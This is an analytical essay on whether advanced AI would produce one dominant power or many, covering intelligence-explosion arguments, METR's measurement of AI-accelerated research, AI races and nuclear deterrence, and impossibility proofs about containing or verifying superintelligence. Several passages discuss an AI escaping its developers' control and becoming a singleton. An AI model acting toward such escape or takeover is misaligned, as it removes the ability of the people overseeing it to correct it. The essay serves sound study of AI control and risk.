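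Cost pushes companies towards such groups, because the most capable model is too expensive for most jobs. Businesses choose cheaper models, and the software that adapts an agent to one field often makes it worse at others. Shared technical standards, such as the Model Context Protocol and Agent2Agent, let agents find tools and pass work to one another. As these connections become cheaper, the network grows denser. Tomašev and colleagues think that general ability could build up gradually as agents gain skills, or appear suddenly when somebody introduces a better program for assigning tasks. People might not notice at first, since no individual agent would pass a test for AGI. Nobody would have to plan it, either, and a companion paper, *Virtual Agent Economies* (2025), treats an unplanned economy of agents, mixed into the human one, as the default.

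Part of this argument has weakened quickly. In 2025, Tomašev and colleagues pointed out that most models failed at software tasks that take a person more than three hours. The best models now often finish tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. As individual models overcome their weaknesses, cost becomes the main reason to combine many of them.

A network of many agents could still leave power with a single owner. The agents might all be copies of one company's model, which Tomašev and colleagues count as an advantage because copies are less likely to work against each other. They add that a coordinating agent could deal with every member directly, without the layers of management that slow down large human organisations. Both features would help one owner run an enormous organisation as a unit. Patchwork AGI would spread power only if different parties owned the agents and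 could withdraw them, and the same is true of Drexler's services.

### Thorstad's doubts about explosive growth

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2024) disputes the premise that matters most to the case for dominance, which is that AI improving AI would bring a long period of accelerating growth. He grants for the sake of argument that general intelligence is a coherent concept and that machines might approach the human level, but he doubts that they would then quickly become hundreds or thousands of times more intelligent than people.

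He first shows how much growth that would take. A thousandfold increase takes almost 350 years at 2% a year, and 20 years even if the quantity doubles every two years. Bostrom's model is far steeper, with intelligence doubling in 7.5 months, reaching a thousand times its starting level in 17.9 months and becoming infinite at 18. Such growth would also have to last, and rapid growth often doesn't. The world's population rose from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975, and a famous model from 1960 predicted that it would become infinite in 2026, but growth slowed and the population is now a little over eight billion.

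Because sustained growth of this kind would be so unusual, Thorstad puts the burden of proof on those who predict it. He gives four reasons to expect a slowdown, one of which is that good ideas become harder to find. In the 1950s a billion dollars of research, adjusted for inflation, yielded more than forty approved drugs in the United States, but by the 2000s it yielded less than one. Chipmakers doubled the number of transistors on a chip about every two years from 1971 to 2014, but by 2014 this took eighteen times as much research effort. Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond where the easiest fish are caught first. He argues that replacing human researchers with AI wouldn't help, because the remaining ideas would still be harder to find.

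Thorstad also points to bottlenecks, such as the time it takes to build mines and chip factories, and to physical limits, since the transistors in the best chips are only about ten times as wide as an atom. Finally, exponential increases in computing power have brought roughly linear gains in performance in chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil reservoir modelling. The best chips had 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022. If intelligence had grown in proportion, computers would have become 33 million times more intelligent, and Thorstad asks what that could mean.

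Thorstad then considers two philosophers who defend explosive growth. David Chalmers argued in 2010 that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. As evidence he compared Alan Turing with an average person, arguing that a relatively small difference between them as designers meant that Turing could design a computer while the average person could design nothing important. Thorstad replies that this is a single case from the earliest days of computing, when easy discoveries were plentiful, so it can't show that the relationship would hold through many rounds of self-improvement. He also objects that Chalmers confuses intelligence with skill at design, and suggests that many of Turing's contemporaries were more intelligent than he was but much less able to design a computer.

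Bostrom gives more detailed reasons to think that AI will stay easy to improve. Thorstad finds some of them plausible but too weak. Bostrom suggests, for example, that a program might absorb the Library of Congress, but Thorstad replies that humanity already has that knowledge and it "has only taken us so far". Other reasons, such as the possibility that one software insight will produce superintelligence, seem to him to restate the hypothesis they are meant to support. The steep curve in Bostrom's model comes from Moore's law, the regular doubling of transistor numbers. Bostrom supposes that a system's capability doubles every eighteen months under constant effort, so each improvement would make the next easier. Thorstad answers that the effort behind Moore's law rose eighteenfold, and that intelligence didn't grow as fast as the hardware improved.

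That answer refutes Bostrom's reading of Moore's law, but the same figures don't rule out an intelligence explosion. The number of transistors on a chip doubled about 21 times between 1971 and 2014, so an eighteenfold rise in effort means each doubling took about 15% more effort than the last. An AI that did twice as much research whenever its software became twice as efficient would bring 100% more effort to the next doubling, so progress would accelerate if AI research resembled chip research. Ideas do get harder to find, but Thorstad would need to show that the difficulty grows faster than the amount of research.

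His point about chess and Go doesn't fill that gap, because more efficient software lets more copies of an AI do research even if no copy is any smarter. Bottlenecks are a more serious problem for the explosion, because extra copies achieve little while they wait for the same computers to finish their experiments. The chip industry, by contrast, had four decades to build new laboratories and factories.

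Less explosive growth would give rival projects and governments more time to react. A singleton would still be possible, and Thorstad doesn't claim otherwise.

### A lead that falls short of dominance

In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) argue against the view that a state should hurry to build AGI before its rivals, partly because the prize, a decisive strategic advantage, may not exist. On growth, they leave open how fast the gains would diminish, citing both Thorstad and a 2025 rejoinder by Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini and Tom Davidson.

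A system that could overwhelm a country equipped with today's AI might not overwhelm a rival one step behind, though people who favour racing seem to assume that AI above some level defeats everything below it. In Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's example, a state might need AI at level 30 to overwhelm competitors still at level 15. They also cite work by Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe on earlier general-purpose technologies, which suggests that AI is unlikely to bring military dominance quickly. On this view, military strength depends mainly on having large numbers of important weapons, such as drones, which a state has to manufacture whatever software it has. *AGI is not a milestone* makes the more general point that capability isn't the same as power, because what an AI system can bring about depends heavily on the environment in which people let it operate. No level of capability is therefore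 by itself the point at which people lose control.

A state that is falling behind can also train its own model on the answers of the leader's model, or steal that model. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum put AI companies at level two or three on a five-level security scale, where the highest level would stop the best-resourced states. If theft fails, a state that expects to lose its independence has strong reasons to sabotage the leader's data centres or even fire missiles at them.

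These options have limits. Stealing a model closes the gap only once, and the thief then needs enough computing power and skill to keep up. AI might also help the leader defend its computers. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum concede that none of their points is conclusive, and consider the objection that an intelligence explosion would put the leader out of reach. Their main reply is that an explosion would also make the leader more likely to lose control of its own AI, in which case no state would have the advantage. That is a good reason for a government not to race, but it doesn't favour a world of many powers, because the escaped AI could become the singleton.

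### Whether a balance of power would last

If several states or AI systems reach superintelligence with comparable power, the balance between them could still end in conquest, a bargain or a merger.

Wu thinks conquest would usually fail because a discovery takes time to become a weapon, and rivals who know the same science can use that time to develop a counter. Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann discovered nuclear fission in 1938, but the United States didn't test an atomic bomb until 1945, and even then it didn't gain control of the world. Wu claims only that a balance of power could last for a significant time. But AI might weaken the nuclear deterrence that has discouraged conquest. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn that AI could help a state find its enemy's submarines and missiles, or let swarms of autonomous weapons attack command centres before anyone could retaliate. A government that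 merely believed its rival could do this might put its forces on high alert and treat an ambiguous signal as an attack.

In 2025, Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed a form of deterrence called "mutual assured AI malfunction", in which each state would threaten to disable any rival project that came close to superintelligence. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think this might work for a while but not permanently. Better algorithms and chips would eventually let a project manage without huge data centres, leaving its rivals little to attack. Better security might defeat hacking and covert sabotage, so that rivals could use only missiles. The threat also works only on a government that understands and believes it.

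Restraint would be fragile even under Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's own payoffs. Two states get 3 each if neither races and 1 each if both do, while a state that races alone gets 3 and leaves its rival with 0. They conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy, since a state certain of its rival's restraint gains nothing by racing. But under these payoffs racing is never worse than restraint, and it is better if there is any chance that the rival will race. If racing alone were worth only 2.5, restraint would be the better choice as long as that chance stayed below one third. The numbers are only illustrative, but they show why Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum want agreements with inspections, which make a rival's restraint easier to believe, and penalties, which reduce the gain from racing.

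*Introducing Plan A* describes a bargain of this kind between the United States and China. American inspectors could audit at least 98.5% of China's AI chips, and China could audit almost all of America's. A secret Chinese project using the remaining 1.5% would have about one sixty-fifth of the computing power at the audited sites. But if software became twice as efficient every year, after six years that project could do what the audited chips can do today. Inspectors would have to find a growing share of the chips, or the agreement would also have to restrict research into better software. An agreement that stopped every violation would itself be a singleton.

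AI systems might also merge in a way that states can't. Two AIs with different goals could jointly design a successor that pursued a compromise between them, and then give it their resources. If each controlled half of the world's resources and spent a fifth of its share on guarding against the other, an equal merger would raise the share of all resources available for each goal from two-fifths to half. But each AI would first have to check that the successor had the agreed goal and that the other had handed over everything, so mistrust could prevent a merger that would benefit both.

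A singleton is likely to last once it forms, whereas a balance of power has to survive every new weapon and crisis. If the yearly risk of collapse never fell, even a small risk would almost certainly end the balance eventually. But the risk might fall, for instance if new technology made defence much easier than attack. Independent settlements in space might also grow too distant for any one power to conquer, which could make the division of power permanent.

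## Evidence on the speed of progress and the size of leads

People who expect one dominant system disagree with those who expect many about whether AI research done by AI keeps speeding up, how far ahead a project can get, and whether a lead would let its owner overpower everyone else. Researchers have measured the pace of progress and, more roughly, the gaps between projects. The only evidence on whether a lead would let its owner overpower everyone else comes from history and from military reasoning about weapons that nobody has built.

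### METR's measurements at Anthropic

The most detailed evidence on the pace of AI research is *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) by METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that tests advanced AI models. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a small METR team spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. The team held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment for the work.

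METR compared Anthropic's progress since October 2025 with its progress over the previous nineteen months. It used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines a model's scores on many tests into one number. Scores rose 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of analysing the scores gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models lowered the figure to 1.4. Overall, METR judged that progress on well-specified tasks had become roughly twice as fast, though it wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3.

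METR also guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain it. Outsiders can't fully check either judgement, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers. Anthropic's own estimates were similar. In the public version of an August 2026 report, the company said that AI was making its research faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and added that the true figure might plausibly be higher.

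Doubling the pace of progress takes much more than twice the research labour, because progress also depends on computing power. Ajeya Cotra, a METR researcher who did not work on the assessment, explains why in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026). A model's capability depends on the computing power used to train it and how efficiently the software uses that power. If computing power grows no faster than before, software has to improve two to three times as fast to double the overall pace. Researchers find software improvements by running experiments, which also need computing power. If labour and experiments matter equally, doubling the pace of software progress takes four times the labour, and tripling it takes nine times. The easy ideas also run out sooner, so Cotra guesses that AI now speeds up Anthropic's researchers about tenfold.

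Anthropic's staff informally put the figure at about twelve, but this is only a loose check on Cotra's estimate because people can misjudge how much a tool helps them. Under Cotra's assumptions, a shortage of computers would slow an intelligence explosion, since ten times the labour produces only about three times the software progress when the computing power for experiments is fixed.

### One speed-up or a continuing one

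People who argue that a single system will dominate expect progress to keep accelerating. At Anthropic, progress may instead have doubled in speed once and then held steady. Data from the company's public models aren't enough to tell which is happening. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) concedes that the public scores could reflect a single jump when Anthropic introduced its Mythos models, with the same rate of progress before and after. METR's data include unreleased models, whose results are hard to explain by a jump alone. But a forum user who replotted the data in *dprkay's Shortform* (2026) found that they also fit a jump followed by growth at 1.63 times the earlier rate. AI may have contributed little to the jump itself. After interviewing the people involved, Anthropic attributed the gains it could identify to human research, according to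 a statement quoted in *Over eight months of progress in two*.

After METR's assessment appeared, a pseudonymous blogger proposed another explanation in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a running thread begun that year. Anthropic may have benefited from the same training method as OpenAI, a year later. OpenAI's models started to improve about twice as fast in the second half of 2024, when the company introduced models that reason at length before answering. It trained them with large-scale reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and training strengthens whatever earns a high score. Anthropic's models sped up by a similar amount in late 2025, and neither company has doubled its pace twice.

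Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* supports part of this account. Progress sped up on three of its four measures of capability around the time reasoning models arrived. The fourth, based on a test called WeirdML, showed no acceleration. That test gives a model five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, unlike the tasks that recent reinforcement learning has focused on.

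METR agrees that causes other than AI probably contributed to the speed-up in late 2025. It disagrees about what has kept progress fast since then, but its reasons are redacted. Readers who can't see them have to weigh METR's judgement against a simpler explanation that fits the public data.

### What pretraining loss shows

OpenAI's data come from pretraining, an earlier stage of training in which a language model learns to predict text. A model's loss measures how badly it predicts. In November 2026 OpenAI published the loss of 13 models it had trained since GPT-3.5, all measured on the same sample of its own code, which it had kept out of the training data. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to the results and found that loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that,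 about seven times as fast.

Loss has stayed informative while many tests have become too easy, but it leaves out everything a model learns from reinforcement learning. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, stressed this limitation when he published the company's loss curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). For example, according to *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026), OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss, but GPT-4o scored 127 on a capability index and o3 scored 149.

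The opposite mismatch appeared in 2026, when the slope of OpenAI's loss curve changed sevenfold but two capability indexes showed no sharp break from their trends. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports METR researchers' hypothesis that models differ in how much they gain from producing longer outputs. Whatever the reason, the change in slope doesn't mean that AI is becoming useful seven times as fast.

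The steep stretch may also have an ordinary cause. The forum post *gw's Shortform* (2026) argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then fixed the problem. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described a model code-named Spud, from about March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. If that is the main cause, the curve should flatten once OpenAI has used up the backlog, but loss could keep falling quickly if AI is finding the improvements.

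### Whether the acceleration will compound

Even if AI caused most of Anthropic's speed-up, the doubling doesn't show what will happen after full automation. Anthropic is still handing its research over to AI, and each task handed over adds research labour. Progress can therefore accelerate during the handover even if ideas are getting harder to find faster than AI is improving. Once AI does all the research, there are no more tasks to hand over, and further acceleration depends on whether a exceeds b in the growth model, meaning that better software adds research effort faster than the remaining problems get harder.

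In 2025, Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden of Forethought, a research group in Oxford, estimated how many times software efficiency doubles whenever total research effort doubles. In their model, progress accelerates if this number is above one. Their central estimate was 1.2, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6. They gave about a 60% chance that fully automating AI research would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one year, and about a 20% chance that it would compress more than ten years into one.

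The range includes both an explosion and a slowdown. It also rests on judgement, because the historical record comes from human researchers whose supply of computers kept growing, not from AI researchers working with a fixed supply. The central figure implies fairly gentle acceleration. If a is 0.6, then b is 0.5, and each doubling of efficiency takes about 7% less time than the one before, compared with 19% in the example where a six-month lead became a 700-fold advantage.

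The time each round of improvement takes would also limit the speed of progress, as Toby Ord discusses in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*. Ord analyses the feedback loops mathematically and doesn't estimate their strength from new data. For pretraining, gw infers a gap of five or six months between OpenAI's Spud and its next major model, and cites outside estimates that the largest training runs take three to four months. At that speed, a six-month lead amounts to about one generation of models. Cheaper training runs would shorten the wait, but a project couldn't go through dozens of generations in a year without training models very differently.

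The evidence favours those who expected AI to speed up AI research, but it doesn't yet show an intelligence explosion. The pace at Anthropic surprised even some forecasters who took the idea seriously. According to Mowshowitz, the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. A second doubling of the pace at Anthropic or OpenAI, without faster growth in computing power, would be strong evidence against sceptics such as Thorstad. If AI took over nearly all the research and progress stayed at about twice its old pace, those who expect an explosion would have to explain why it hadn't sped up further.

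### How far ahead the leaders are

The lead among American companies has already changed hands. According to nostalgebraist, OpenAI overtook its rivals by accelerating in 2024, and Anthropic caught up and moved ahead by accelerating about a year later. OpenAI's advantage in training methods therefore lasted about a year. By November 2026, Anthropic's best public model, Claude Fable 5.2, and OpenAI's, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored about the same on Epoch AI's capability index. Google's Gemini 4 is also among the strongest public models.

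The best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, come from Chinese companies and are some months behind the best closed models. A government without a leading AI company of its own can therefore use a model not far behind the best, but it won't learn how to build the next one by downloading it.

China is further behind in computing power, partly because the United States has restricted exports of the most advanced AI chips to it since 2022. This gap will matter more as AI takes over research, because computing power will then determine how many researchers a project has. A project with a tenth of its rival's computing power could run only about a tenth as many copies of the same AI researcher. China could therefore fall further behind even if it had the same software.

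Public models may also understate the leaders' advantage. The forecaster Peter Wildeford, quoted by Mowshowitz, points out that AI companies have unreleased models more powerful than their public ones and can use them with perhaps 10,000 times as much computing power as an ordinary customer. In METR's assessment, the scores of two of Anthropic's internal models differed by 1.6 to 1.7 points from those of public models of the same date, which dprkay converts into about three weeks of progress at the current rate of 29 points a year. But dprkay thinks the models in each pair are versions of the same underlying model, so the comparison shows little about how far a new generation advances before its release.

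Companies are guarding their methods more closely than their results. Anthropic redacted information that it thought could speed up its competitors. When OpenAI published its loss data, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledged that the data gave competitors "a clearer picture of where we stand" (quoted in Mowshowitz, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, 2026). Kaplan released Anthropic's curve within weeks. A rival can see from a loss curve how good a model is and roughly when it improved, but still has to find out how. Companies' secrecy about their methods supports Yudkowsky's expectation that leading projects would keep their discoveries secret. So far, though, it has not stopped competitors from catching up.

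Leads in earlier technology races varied widely. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom tabulated several of them, including these four:

| Technology | First | Second | Approximate gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic bomb | United States, 1945 | Soviet Union, 1949 | 4 years |
| Satellite | Soviet Union, 1957 | United States, 1958 | 4 months |
| Person in space | Soviet Union, 1961 | United States, 1961 | Under a month |
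| Missile with several independently aimed warheads | United States, 1970 | Soviet Union, 1975 | 5 years |

The gaps between AI companies are towards the shorter end of this range. The comparison is limited, because a country's first atomic test was a definite goal, and another year of work by a rival did not make the bomb obsolete. The leading AI company keeps improving its systems, and the value of its lead depends on how fast they improve.

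On present evidence, several projects of comparable power are more likely than one far ahead of the rest, at least among American companies. This is less certain between countries because of the gap in computing power. If a company stayed more than a year ahead of every competitor while progress was accelerating, that would be good evidence for one project pulling far ahead. Outsiders might not notice such a lead if the company kept its best models for its own use. METR's assessment shows that an independent group can examine unreleased models, but measuring a secret lead would require similar access to several companies at once.

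### Whether a lead could overcome nuclear deterrence

A rival with nuclear weapons is the hardest test for the claim that a lead in AI brings dominance. Rendall and colleagues discuss two methods of overcoming such a rival: destroying its submarines and mobile launchers, and building a missile defence that lets nothing through. They cite an essay on the nuclear revolution by James Fearon, a political scientist at Stanford, in Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025). By their account, he argues that countermeasures could defeat both methods and that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome those countermeasures. They also cite him among those who point out that even a brilliant idea has no effect until it has gone through procurement and production.

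The attacker has to succeed almost everywhere at once. Suppose a country has ten missile submarines at sea and an attacker has a 95% chance of sinking each one. If the chances are independent, the attacker sinks all ten only about 60% of the time. Even if the chance of sinking each submarine is 99%, at least one survives in about one attack in ten, and a single submarine can carry enough warheads to destroy many cities. The defender can lower the attacker's odds further by adding decoys, building more launchers or moving them more often.

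This arithmetic is less reassuring if the chances are not independent. A new sensor that could detect submarines anywhere in the ocean would expose all ten at once, and a cyberattack on their communications might stop orders from reaching any of them. The Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* accepts that superintelligence might produce a "wonder weapon" able to disable an enemy's command systems and outperform anything the enemy has. Fearon's argument is therefore stronger against gradual improvements in search and interception, which give a rival time to respond, than against a secret discovery that defeats many defences at once.

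Some writers think human judgement is nearly worthless on whether a superintelligence could disarm a nuclear power. Rendall and colleagues compare people who speculate about this to gorillas wondering how humans might defeat them. The comparison is a good reason not to rule out surprises, but it doesn't show that they are likely.

Espionage could shorten a lead before the leader used it to build any weapons. Several analysts cited by Rendall and colleagues expect spying to make any advantage temporary. Stealing a model would help a rival most if it had similar hardware to the leader, because with fewer chips it could run fewer copies.

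Governments might also go to war over an advantage that doesn't exist. Inspectors can't count AI capability the way they count missiles, and current tests of it are often inaccurate. Rendall and colleagues warn that two governments could each expect to win a war, especially if one had secretly broken into the other's systems. They see some reasons to expect restraint, since many officials dismiss superintelligence as science fiction and both leading countries have nuclear weapons. That restraint might fail if one side saw that its rival's AI was improving explosively. The United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba in 1962, and a government might take a similar risk to avoid permanent domination.

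Small leads don't remove this danger. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, model two states that can either race to superintelligence or pause. Racing is most tempting when the two are nearly level, because cutting corners on safety could then decide who wins. A pause becomes easier to sustain as the advantage from winning shrinks. The model assumes a 15% risk of catastrophe for a state that races, and it doesn't test whether the winner would dominate. But it does show that doubts about dominance could affect what states do, if governments share them.

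The evidence favours those who doubt that a lead of a few months would let the leader dominate a nuclear power. Nobody has tested what a lead of several years in superintelligence would do. The clearest reason for the doubters to reconsider would be proof that a state could continuously track all of a rival's missile submarines. Another would be automated factories that turned a new design into thousands of working interceptors within weeks. A state that could track the submarines would probably hide it, because a rival that found out would start changing them. The lack of public evidence for such tracking is therefore only weak evidence that no state can do it.

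## Proofs that a superintelligent system cannot be controlled

A lead in AI is worth having only if whoever holds it can control the AI. Some researchers argue that controlling a superintelligence is mathematically impossible, however good the engineering. Most of their proofs rest on results from the 1930s about what one computer program can determine about another. Few people dispute those results, but many disagree about what they imply for a machine that somebody might build.

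### Four ways to stop a car

Yampolskiy (2020), in *On Controllability of AI*, makes the broadest case. He asks how humanity can "remain safely in control while benefiting from a superior form of intelligence", and illustrates his four kinds of control with what a self-driving car might do when its passenger tells it to stop:

- Under explicit control, the car stops at once, even in the middle of a highway.
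- Under implicit control, it stops at the first safe place, perhaps on the shoulder.
- Under aligned control, it works out that the passenger probably needs a toilet and pulls in at the next rest stop.
- Under delegated control, it doesn't wait for an order. It stops at a gym because it calculates that the passenger would benefit from a workout.

Yampolskiy thinks explicit control is unsafe because people give ambiguous, contradictory and malicious orders. He also offers a proof that explicit control is impossible. If someone orders the AI to disobey, it will be disobeying whether it follows the order or not, so it can't obey. The proof works, but it shows only that no system can follow every order a person can state. A soldier couldn't follow that order either, but would still be under command. An AI that said the order made no sense and carried out all the others would be under control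 in every way that matters for safety.

In discussing delegated control, Yampolskiy criticizes Yudkowsky's proposal that an AI should do what we would want "if we knew more, thought faster" and had become the people we wished to be. Yampolskiy objects that those improved people would not be us, so an AI that carried out their wishes would answer to them and not to anyone alive today. He adds that a superintelligent adviser must have different values from ours, since an adviser with the same values would be of little use. This last argument is weak, because a doctor and a patient can both want the patient to live, and the doctor is still useful because she knows more medicine.

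Implicit and aligned control lie between the two extremes, and Yampolskiy argues that they trade safety against control without guaranteeing either. That is plausible, but it depends on what counts as a guarantee. He demands complete certainty of both safety and control, and holds that partial safety doesn't exist when human survival is at stake. Yet a 1% chance of extinction is far better than a 50% chance, even for people who want no chance of it. He accepts that researchers can make AI safer, but doesn't think it would be safe enough.

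### The halting problem

Yampolskiy supports his case with impossibility results from many fields, including control theory, economics and voting. Of these, the halting problem bears most directly on checking an AI.

In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no program can correctly predict, in every case, whether a program will halt or run forever. If a perfect halting-checker existed, someone could write a contrary program that takes the code of any program and uses the checker to predict whether that program would halt when given its own code. The contrary program would then run forever if the checker predicted halting, and halt if the checker predicted running forever. When the contrary program is run on its own code, the checker's prediction is wrong either way, so a perfect checker can't exist.

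People can still predict what many individual programs will do, such as one that counts to ten and stops. They can also confirm that a program halts by running it until it does. But if a program hasn't halted yet, waiting longer never proves that it will run forever.

### From halting to harm

Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021), in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, turn the halting problem into a theorem about AI. They imagine a perfect harm-checker, which takes any program and any input and always reports correctly, in finite time, whether running the program would harm people. A containment system would block whatever the checker flagged and allow everything else. The proof that no such checker exists has five steps:

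1. Take any program T and any input I. Running T on I in an isolated computer harms nobody.
2. Write a second program, HaltHarm, that runs T on I and, if T finishes, carries out a harmful action.
3. HaltHarm does harm if T halts. If T runs forever, HaltHarm never reaches the harmful step.
4. Apply the harm-checker to HaltHarm. The answer reveals whether T halts on I.
5. Since T and I could be anything, the harm-checker would solve the halting problem, which is impossible.

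The proof doesn't depend on what the harm is. If the second step displayed a blue square instead, the same reasoning would prove that no program can determine which programs will ever display a blue square. The mathematician Henry Gordon Rice had already proved in 1953 that no program can answer, for all programs, a yes-or-no question about what programs do, unless the answer is the same for every program.

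The theorem therefore applies to phone apps as much as to superintelligence. Alfonseca and colleagues acknowledge this, writing that nobody can prove that opening an app won't lead to a nuclear war, yet people use their phones every day without trouble. They doubt that the same practical confidence would be justified for a superintelligence, partly because learning systems change their behaviour.

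### Particular programs and cautious checkers

The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge replied within weeks. Its *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021) points out that engineers only need to check the program they intend to run, not every possible program. No general procedure can prove or disprove every mathematical statement, but mathematicians have proved Pythagoras' theorem. Likewise, engineers have proved that the code of a whole operating system does what its designers specified.

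Alfonseca and colleagues had tried to close this gap by also assuming that a superintelligence must be able to run any program, because problems such as epidemics and climate change are too complex for a more restricted machine. Checking such a machine on every possible input would then be as hard as checking every program. CSER answers that engineers could design an AI that doesn't run arbitrary programs. A person with pencil and paper can also carry out any program, but people have reasons for what they compute, and a useful AI would similarly run mostly programs that were likely to finish and help with its task.

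Even an AI that runs arbitrary programs need not let them act on the world. Web browsers work this way. Most websites send the browser a program that a stranger wrote, and nobody checks whether it halts, but the browser gives it no direct access to the computer's files. Attackers sometimes find a flaw in this barrier, but it still protects people by limiting what a program can do, without anyone having to predict its behavior.

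A checker can also err on the side of caution. Alfonseca and colleagues conclude that any practical checker will have some error rate, but all of its errors could be false alarms. *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) gives the example of eBPF, which adds small programs to the core of an operating system. Its checker accepts only programs it can prove safe, so it rejects some harmless ones. The theorem allows this because it rules out only a checker that is always right.

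Caution makes a checker less useful, and one that rejected every program would be perfectly safe but useless. Some loss is unavoidable even for individual cases. *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-level Reasoning* (2025) proves that a deterministic system that is accurate, and that people trust to be accurate, must leave unanswered some questions that people can settle about whether a particular program halts on a particular input. But no theorem establishes how much useful work a cautious checker would have to block.

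Present-day AI is poorly suited to this kind of proof. A neural network is a huge set of numbers adjusted by training, and nobody can read them the way an engineer reads ordinary code. *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) calls superhuman general AI "inherently uncontrollable" because people could neither understand nor predict it. The difficulty of understanding neural networks is a better reason for concern than the halting problem, but it comes from how companies build AI now and might not apply to every possible design.

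Yampolskiy grants that researchers could in theory design an AI they could check, but he doubts they will. He notes that about 10,000 people might attend a leading machine learning conference, and perhaps 100 of them its safety workshop. He calculates that if safety researchers were ten times as productive as the others, there would be about a 9% chance that the first AGI came from people who had designed it for safety. He treats the other 91% as the chance of having to deal with an arbitrary program. These figures are a poor guide, because attendance at a workshop doesn't measure how much safety work a company does. An AI built by people outside the safety field isn't an arbitrary program either, because its developers train and test it for useful behaviour. But his practical worry is still reasonable, because companies choose designs mainly for what they can do, and the design that is easiest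 to check may not be the most capable.

### Machines that always halt

*Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2025) proposes building AI from parts that always finish running. A standard neural network with a fixed number of layers performs a fixed number of calculations for each input, so it always finishes. Suppose someone has also written a judge, a program that decides whether an output is acceptable for a given input. If the inputs have a fixed length, an engineer could in principle run the network on every possible input and apply the judge to every output.

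The halting problem is no longer an obstacle, but there are too many possible inputs to check them all. An input of 1,000 bits, enough for about 125 characters of text, has roughly 10<sup>301</sup> possible values, while the observable universe contains about 10<sup>80</sup> atoms.

Melo and colleagues therefore recommend a filter that applies the judge to each output just before release and replaces any that the judge rejects with a harmless stock response. This way, nobody has to examine all the possible inputs beforehand.

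AI agents complicate this because they run a model in a loop that may never end, even if each pass through the model ends. Melo and colleagues propose adding a counter that forces the whole agent into a final state after a set number of steps. Writing the judge is a larger difficulty, because whether a message to a laboratory or a bank does harm depends on facts outside the computer. A judge that checks one output at a time may also miss a harmful plan made up of innocent-looking steps. Melo and colleagues acknowledge that a machine that always halts isn't necessarily aligned, and that defining the judge is the main practical problem.

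### Systems that rewrite themselves

In *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, Gumbau Mezquita (2026) replies that making machines finite doesn't solve enough of the problem. An exhaustive search can in principle check any one finite machine, but a theorem that Boris Trakhtenbrot published in 1950 implies that no program can check a property across all possible finite machines. Even a single machine may be too large to search in practice, just as chess has a finite number of positions but too many for any computer to examine.

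An operator usually needs a guarantee only about the machine in use, not about all finite machines. Gumbau Mezquita argues that the wider guarantee matters for an AI that rewrites itself, because it could turn into any of those machines. He proves that no program can determine, for every such system, whether its next change will preserve its status as safe or unsafe. The proof applies Rice's theorem to the property of preserving that status, rather than to safety itself.

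The proof assumes that the system can run any program and that its method of changing itself would make at least one safe system unsafe. It also assumes that the effect of a change depends only on the system's behavior, not on how its code is written. It counts a system that never produces any output as unsafe, which is an odd rule, but a similar proof would work without it.

Today's leading models fit these assumptions only loosely. Training sets a model's parameters, the company tests the model, and the parameters normally stay fixed while customers use it. The model's behaviour can still change with the text it reads and any notes it keeps. The assumptions would be a much better fit for an AI that did all of a company's research and installed its own successors without waiting for anyone to test them.

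Gumbau Mezquita also sets out what developers would have to give up to escape the theorem. They could allow the system only a fixed set of changes, which would limit how much it could improve. They could make it stop after every change until a checker had approved the new version, which would take time. Or they could accept statistical evidence in place of proof. A system could also adopt only changes that came with a proof of safety, much as eBPF admits only programs that its checker can prove safe, but it would then miss some good improvements. In a race, a rival that skipped the proofs might pull ahead, so developers may find these restrictions hard to keep to.

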